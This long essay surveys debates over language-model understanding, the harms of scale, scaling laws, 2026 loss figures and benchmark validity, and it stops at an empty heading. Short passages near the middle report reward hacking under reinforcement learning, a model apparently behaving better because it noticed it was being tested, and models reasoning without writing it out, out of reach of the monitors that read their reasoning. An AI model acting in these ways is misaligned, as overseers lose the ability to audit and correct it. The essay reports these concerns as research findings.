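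Bender and Koller can therefore keep their conclusion about reference, at least for models trained only on text, but not their conclusion that A will detect the octopus. A can only send the octopus messages, not hand it objects such as a coconut, and a good enough grasp of how things relate might be all it needs to answer them.

### What happened to the predictions

Bender and Koller made an unusually specific forecast in their paper. They asked GPT-2 five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

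This turned out to be false almost at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, came out shortly before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented their paper. Given a few solved examples, the largest version of GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right and about 80 percent of three-digit additions. GPT-3 was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, since OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Text-trained models can also explain how to build a catapult, as Gyges points out.

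Bender and Koller's forecast was reasonable when they made it. They cite a study in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on particular words that happened to go with the right answers. When researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing. Others in the field did not foresee what came next either. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported in an oral history that the growth and power of large language models took many specialists in language processing entirely by surprise.

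A defender could say that addition turned out to be a task that a system can do by manipulating form, but if every success is explained this way, no result could ever count against the prediction. Bender and Koller come close to this with machine translation. They say that accurate translation by a model trained only on separate texts in the two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, then suggest that it might show that translation does not require understanding. That position is coherent, but anyone who takes it can no longer infer from a model's lack of understanding that the model will fail at any particular task.

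Bender's remark about chance is even weaker. A system that was right only by chance would not reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On a charitable reading, she may have meant that nothing in the training rewards a model for telling the truth. This is roughly right for pre-training, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true, but wrong for reinforcement learning on checked answers. A more modest prediction, that models will be less reliable than their best results suggest, especially in unfamiliar situations, could still be right. The taxi experiment supports it, and it does not depend on any theory of meaning.

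### The reader's part in the illusion

The warning about readers still applies when models perform better, and is probably more urgent. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the effect to ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. If someone typed "You hate me", it could ask what made them think so. Weizenbaum expected people to lose the illusion once they knew about the rules. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program.

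Bender argues that people make sense of any text by imagining the mind behind it. This usually works well, since people write most text. A chatbot's output triggers the same process even if no mind is behind it.

ELIZA also weakens the common argument that a chatbot must understand because talking to it feels like talking to someone who does. A few dozen rules could produce that feeling in 1966, so it is very poor evidence of understanding. Experiments such as those on Othello-GPT are therefore more informative than transcripts of impressive conversations. However, ELIZA does not show that the feeling is always mistaken.

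### The range of opinion

In a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023) report this result in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, which reviews the arguments on both sides.

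Views range from those of researchers who think large models already understand language, though not in every way that people do, to those of researchers who compare a model to a library, which contains a great deal of knowledge but understands none of it. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that models may instead develop a form of understanding unlike ours, based on far more statistical connections than a person could hold in mind. If they are right, it may be better to find out which kinds of problem each form of understanding can handle than to look for a yes or no answer.

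### Bender and her critics in 2026

Bender returned to these arguments several times in 2026, including in a February lecture and a June 30 IEEE Spectrum interview about the 2021 paper. Her position on meaning has hardly changed. In the encyclopedia article, she grants that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA but holds that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which treated program tests and photographs paired with text as more than form.

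Her lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, restates the octopus test and puts more weight on what people do when they communicate. She sums this up on one slide as "The meaning is not in the text." Suppose a friend wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. If you say yes, your friend may conclude that you recommend taking it, although you never said so. The conclusion depends on what each of you assumes about the other. This is a good account of human conversation, but it does not show that a machine could not make the same inference.

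The lecture also addresses the familiar retort that people might be stochastic parrots too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender considers such comparisons dehumanizing. The 2020 paper contains a more direct answer, based on how children learn. In one experiment, infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish sounds of Mandarin from a person who played with them but not from television. Children evidently need more than exposure to form, but it does not follow that a machine with vastly more text has the same needs.

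In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe systems by what people build or use them to do, and to avoid metaphors that suggest thought. This advice follows from the warning about readers, and someone who believes that models do represent the world could adopt much of it.

Some people who like the phrase have narrowed its use. Margaret Mitchell co-authored the 2021 paper and is not related to the Mitchell who wrote the survey. Her 2026 post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, applies the term to language models but not to the larger systems that companies build around them. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio prefers to describe AI agents as "stochastic flocks" rather than parrots.

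Gyges thinks the phrase has become a liability for AI ethics because anyone with an internet connection can see that these systems often work, so critics who deny it lose credibility. Those critics also cannot explain harms that arise because the systems work, such as the Chinese government's use of language models to monitor ethnic minorities. This objection is effective against the prediction about performance but has much less force against Bender's other concerns. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) quoted her asking regulators to attend to harms to the environment, labour, education and healthcare. Data centres use the same electricity whether or not their models understand anything, and students can hand in a chatbot's essays only because the essays are good enough to pass.

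## Model scale as a source of harm and as a driver of general ability

The 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" is mainly about the question in its subtitle, *Can Language Models Be Too Big?* Bender and colleagues answered yes, because a model's energy use, its financial cost and the difficulty of knowing what is in its training data all grow with its size. Around the same time, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found that larger models trained on more text predict text better, and that a short formula can forecast the improvement. Many AI ethics researchers therefore came to see scale as a cause of harm, while many in AI safety saw it as the main reason to expect powerful AI soon.

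### The case against size

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bender and colleagues list BERT at 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and GPT-3, from 2020, at 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first raises the environmental harm of large models. It cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that developing one translation model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The people harmed by these emissions are often not the people who benefit from the models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The cost of computing also shuts out researchers with small budgets. In one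 case, a design search that improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on a standard scale cost about $150,000.

The figure of 284 tonnes was far too high. Patterson and colleagues, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), used Google's own records to show that the search had emitted about 3 tonnes. But they also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, about what 110 average people emit in a year, so the concern was reasonable for the next generation of models.

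The 2021 paper also argues that a huge collection of web text is not representative. OpenAI chose pages for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering the data can make it even less representative. The developers of one large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. A model trained on the remaining pages learns the dominant view of these groups better than it learns how they see themselves.

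Finally, developers incur what Bender and colleagues call "documentation debt" when they collect a dataset without recording its contents and it becomes too large to document afterwards. Reading GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text at normal speed, day and night, would take a person about 700 years. Bender and colleagues recommend budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as the budget covers.

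None of these objections requires a low opinion of what the models can do. The paper's broader advice, to pursue research that doesn't depend on ever larger models, does require a low opinion. The paper argues that language models can only manipulate linguistic form, and that the extra expense therefore buys only a limited kind of progress.

### Later evidence on larger datasets and larger models

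Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits AI datasets, tested the claim about data with Prabhu and other colleagues in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023). They compared two public collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M with about 400 million samples and LAION-2B-en with about 2 billion. They ran an automatic hate-speech detector on the captions and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger set. Since that set is also five times as large, it contains about 5.6 times as many hateful captions.

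This comparison involves only two datasets, and LAION's developers used a slightly looser filter for the second, so size may not be the only cause. Still, it is evidence against the hope that bad material becomes diluted as a dataset grows.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models trained on the two collections by having them choose among labels such as "human being", "criminal" and "gorilla" for standardized photographs of faces. For the larger type of model, moving from the small dataset to the big one raised the probability of labelling a Black man a criminal by 65 percent and a Latino man by 69 percent. For the smaller type, the same change lowered these probabilities by 20 and 47 percent. Models trained on more data were also less likely to label people as apes. More data therefore reduced some racist errors and increased others,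 and the direction depended partly on the size of the model. This complicates the claim that scale amplifies bias, but it also counts against the expectation that scale would remove it.

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker extend the case to the whole industry. They dispute that better performance comes simply from scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. Small models often beat older, much larger ones, and on many tasks the benefit of size levels off. They also argue that demand for computing power is growing faster than performance, that research is moving away from problems that don't suit huge models, and that the few companies able to pay are gaining control over the field.

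Luccioni had earlier measured part of this harm with Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023). A small model built to judge whether a text is positive or negative emitted about 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 texts, while BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose language model, emitted about 4.7 grams for the same job. This is good evidence that people often use large models where small ones would do, but it provides little evidence about tasks that no small model can perform.

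### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. The best-known examples come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained models with anything from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, its average prediction error per token, on text it had not seen. As long as data and training time were plentiful, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* roughly as follows:

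*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a drop of about 16 percent. A model with 1 billion parameters should have a loss of about 2.38, and one with 10 billion about 1.99. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token therefore rises from about 9 percent to about 14 percent.

Because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.076)). But the formula let a laboratory train a few cheap models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a very expensive one before paying to train it.

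The 2020 paper also gave developers mistaken advice about how to use more computation. For a tenfold increase, it recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, each by a little over three times for ten times the computation. The earlier team had not adjusted a key training setting to the length of each run, which made additional data seem less useful than it was.

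The DeepMind team fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*):

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In the loss formula, Gopher's size term is about 0.05 and its data term about 0.25, so a bigger model would have reduced the loss very little. DeepMind used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla also scored 67.5 percent on a broad test of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

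Chinchilla partly supported the critics of model size, since many models of the time were larger than they needed to be. But the remedy was to train on nearly five times as much text, which makes the documentation problem worse. No one can predict text perfectly, and the constant 1.69 estimates the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became.

### From lower loss to new abilities

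Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed especially hard to predict. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then their scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, tests on current models give little warning that future models will have them.

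Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps usually come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect answer in about 0.1 percent of attempts. At 70 percent accuracy per token the figure is 3 percent, at 90 percent it is 35 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers earn credit.

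To test this explanation, they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, and its improvement became smooth. With larger test sets, they found that the small models had been doing better than chance all along. In a big collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or close to it. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

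This account convincingly explains most of the published jumps, but it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. People usually care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether every digit of a sum is right or whether a cyberattack completes its last step. To forecast such results, researchers need to know in advance which smooth quantity to track and how it converts into success. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also found some exceptions. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular level, even when the scoring was smooth.

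### The fall in loss during 2026

Frontier laboratories kept their loss figures secret until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). His figures are for log-perplexity, which is another name for loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Pachocki wants laboratories to use this measure for shared safety limits.

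GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test set, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of about 0.76. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40 to about 47 percent. The loss again fell by 16 percent, as the 2020 formula predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters, although the test texts are different and better methods also contributed a lot to the newer model's result. The practical change was much larger than one would expect from these numbers. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that he expects more such capabilities at losses between roughly 0.70 and 0.68.

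Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nobody had forecast which abilities would appear at which loss. So the problem that Wei and colleagues raised remains, even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about its usual cause.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, calculated how fast pretraining loss had been falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

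Some writers offer less dramatic explanations than a general acceleration. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, because newer models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the loss of 19 publicly downloadable models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of results agreed closely.

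Anthropic's figures further support gw's explanation. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The numbers appear in a Chinese news report on his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Anthropic's rate slightly more than doubled between those periods, which suggests that pre-training progress has sped up but that some of OpenAI's sevenfold jump was specific to OpenAI.

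### What loss leaves out

Loss measures the base model, before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports figures that show how much ability this measure leaves out. The ability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
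| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after the base model. This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived.

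Ivanov estimated the size of this effect using downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, while the best of these models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of the progress (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent) would therefore have continued even if loss had not improved. He is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

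It is also unclear how much pre-training progress comes from scale. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki attributes progress mainly to computing power and describes new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. Kaplan thinks algorithms now matter so much that training computation is a poor guide to ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold at which California and New York laws begin to classify a model as a frontier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly finds that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold each year.

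These positions are closer than they look. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that save more computation in larger training runs. These innovations hardly help small laboratories but greatly help those already planning to train huge models.

### Whether the gains are worth the costs

The two views of scale are compatible as descriptions of fact. A training run can emit hundreds of tonnes of carbon dioxide, use more hateful text than the previous run and still produce a more capable model. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that models like BERT had benefited continuously from more parameters and more data. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker come closer to a factual dispute when they deny that performance comes from scale. But their evidence, that small new models beat large old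 ones, concerns improvements in methods, which Kaplan and Epoch AI also emphasize. When the method stays the same, more parameters and more data still reduce the loss.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities disagree about whether the improvement from scale justifies the harm, partly because they hold different beliefs about capabilities. In 2021 it was reasonable to describe the benefit of scale as a few points on language benchmarks, and few people would accept harm as serious as the flooding of an island for that. The models of 2026 prove mathematical theorems that had long been open, so the benefit is now much larger. Critics who opposed scaling only because its benefits were so small should have changed their minds.

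Bender and colleagues also objected that the harms of large models fall on people who get few of the benefits, and better models do not remove this objection. A cure for a disease might eventually reach the Maldives, but a model that writes better code for firms in California does not compensate people in the Maldives for its emissions. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could therefore accept every number in the scaling laws and still reject the trade-off. Even if the largest models are valuable for some tasks, that does not justify using one to sort film reviews.

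### Whether scale is where the danger lies

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) attributes much of the harm of language models directly to their size. Training them produces emissions, and their datasets are too large for anyone to inspect, however capable the models turn out to be. Most safety researchers consider size dangerous only because it makes models more capable. If capability comes increasingly from other sources, a limit on size will miss much of the danger that concerns them.

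Safety researchers disagree among themselves about this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) favour a cap on pre-training performance as a first step. But they think it plausible that further training could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a cap would not work for long. They add that a company could cheat, because a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

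Kaplan goes further and argues that a cap could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can encourage reward hacking. The evidence, reported by 机器之心, comes from Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the most capable, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in avoiding limits on its base models.

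Pachocki sees a danger that these scores would not reveal in stronger base models. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, he reports that as pre-training improves, models can do more without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for the monitors to read.

Even a cap that satisfied Pachocki would do little to address the concerns raised in the 2021 paper. It would limit how well a base model predicts text, but it would not limit how much electricity a company uses or require anyone to document the data. A company that reached the limit could use the same computing power for reinforcement learning instead.

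## What benchmark scores show about ability

Pre-training loss leaves out much of what a finished model can do, so people who argue about AI's abilities more often cite benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. Companies announce benchmark scores with almost every new model, and many ethics researchers treat rising scores as advertising, while many safety researchers treat them as a warning.

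### How a benchmark is built and scored

A benchmark is a set of tasks that should require a chosen ability, with a fixed rule for scoring the results. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning with grade-school word problems. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and the model's score is the percentage that match exactly.

The score also depends on how people run the test. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI may have used better scaffolding, more computation or a different subset of the problems. Luck also matters when a test is short. GPT-5 Pro once set a record of 13 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it beat its nearest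 rival by one problem out of 48, which is not a statistically significant difference.

### The museum of everything

The best-known criticism of benchmarks comes from Deborah Raji, who also led the 2022 study of AI products that do not work. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues, 2021) traces today's benchmarks to the 1980s, when researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began training their systems on the same public data and having a referee score them on the same task. This worked well because the test resembled the job that buyers wanted done. Speech recognizers, for example, were tested on transcribing speech.

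Raji and colleagues object to the later use of benchmarks to measure general abilities such as "language understanding". Their paper's title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

They compare two famous benchmarks to this museum. GLUE is a set of English-language tasks that its designers presented as a test of general language understanding. The designers collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then removed many for practical reasons such as licensing. They had no theory of what understanding involves to guide the choice. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects. But 45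 percent of its images came from the United States and only about 1 percent each from China and India. Searching the web in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and even of spices.

Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that expanding a benchmark would not change this. They would keep benchmarks for specific, practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as audits and error analysis.

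This conclusion is too strong if it means that a finite test can never support a general claim. A poll of a thousand people can support claims about a country of millions because the pollster can draw people at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require understanding language, so the objection is very effective against GLUE. It is less effective against a test whose designers sample from a known population of tasks.

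### Construct validity and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. It can be low even when every question is sound. For example, many AI developers use the AIME, a mathematics exam, as a benchmark. The exam does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still fail at similar problems with larger numbers.

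Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports a small example of scores differing across abilities. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record on a combined index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

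Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data, so that a high score may partly reflect memorization. This can happen without dishonesty, since developers train models on much of the public web. Developers can also gradually fit their models to a popular benchmark by keeping whatever methods raise their score on it, even if no model ever sees the questions. Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by keeping questions secret or continually writing new ones.

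Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well researchers deal with these problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these papers. They found that:

- 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested;
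- fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks;
- 12 percent relied entirely on whatever data were easily available, and another 27 percent did so in part;
- only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models;
- 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The review covers academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own. The experts also disagreed on some judgements. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the faults are common enough that this hardly affects the conclusion.

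Bean and colleagues are more hopeful about benchmarks than Raji and colleagues were in 2021. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that contamination has inflated the scores. They object mainly to people taking the results as a measure of general logical reasoning. On this view, a benchmark can be good evidence for a narrow claim.

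### The danger of underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who had helped design GLUE, accepts that hype is a serious problem but argues that many papers describe current systems as much less capable than they are.

His clearest example concerns SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically altered its passages in ways that fooled models but not people. The best model they studied fell from 81 to 39 points out of 100. Later papers kept citing this result as a fact about "current" systems, but by 2019 a newer model had scored 69 on the same altered passages, roughly halving the error.

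Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model that researchers could have tested in almost the same way scored 96 percent. Anyone who read widely in the field would have been comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

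Some tests are also misleading because of how people collect the questions. In an adversarial test set, the writers keep only questions that a particular model gets wrong, so that model scores zero by design. Any model that makes even occasional mistakes would score zero on a set built this way from its own errors. Bowman accuses Bender and her co-authors of misusing such results by citing them in the stochastic parrots paper as evidence that language models understand nothing. This criticism seems fair, because critics who want benchmark designers to justify their claims should apply the same standard to the tests that models fail.

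Underclaiming can harm the causes of both communities. An employer who sees that a hiring program works well for the company has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warning that it discriminates. Gyges made a similar complaint about the word "parrot" years later. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems, because governments and companies will not plan for dangers that experts call remote. Bowman includes catastrophic risks among these dangers but calls the arguments for them inconclusive.

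Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. He asks less of people who report successes because, he argues, developers deliberately preserve successes from one generation of models to the next but try to eliminate failures. This is usually true, but Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of AI agents has improved slowly, which shows that some failures last for years. Bowman's examples do not show how common underclaiming was, since he picked most of them to illustrate the problem.

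Bowman's concern about outdated results is even more relevant now that models improve so quickly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, published in May 2026, reports that no model had reached 25 percent on FrontierMath as of September 2025. It dates the claim, as Bowman would want, but the best score had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, months before the paper was published.

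### FrontierMath: hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath consists of 338 original problems written by mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, all but twelve are private. A model may run code while it works, and then submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

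The forecaster Benjamin Todd reports that the top score reached 94 percent by September 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI also began to solve the hardest problems. Epoch AI had said that some of these might remain beyond AI for decades, but *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that solved 23 of the 48 it was given in May. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, and the system's developers did not see them.

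Some of the rise may come from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed or removed 42 percent of the problems because they contained errors. The news aggregator backlist, in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that this raised scores for all models but left their ranking mostly unchanged. It is worrying that so many errors survived in a benchmark that experts had written and checked. But the corrections cannot explain a score of 94 percent on the corrected test.

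OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts the controversy that followed when it emerged that the company also held nearly all of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI kept back 50 problems for independent testing. OpenAI agreed not to train on the rest, but the agreement was verbal, which is weak protection for a test that so many people rely on.

FrontierMath provides good evidence that models can find correct answers to very difficult, precisely stated questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that it does not test whether the reasoning behind an answer is valid, because only the final answer is graded. It also does not test whether a model can decide which questions are worth asking. In most jobs, somebody has to work out what the problem is before anyone can solve it, and there is rarely a single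 correct answer to check the result against.

### The Remote Labor Index: paid projects

The Remote Labor Index is much closer to ordinary work. It was built by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

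An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Many failures were crude. Nearly 18 percent of submissions contained corrupted or unusable files, and one agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 100 projects. The post also reported about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

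The objection about the museum mostly doesn't apply to this benchmark, because its designers started from Upwork's list of 64 categories of work instead of inventing tasks. But the final set covers only 23 of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and they acknowledge that an AI could score 100 percent and still do worse than people at the excluded work. Their judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, which is long enough to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle mistake in a building plan. As AI work improves, more of its faults will probably be subtle.

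An agent that succeeds on 41 percent of projects is also less useful than one would expect from that figure if nobody knows in advance which projects those will be. The client has to check all of its work, and some clients hire a freelancer because they can't judge the work themselves.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI's staff tried six models on tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard the staff expect of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability. One research institute is a small sample, but the result shows that the best model on a collection of tests may still fall short at a particular job.

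### AA-Omniscience: guessing when the answer is unknown

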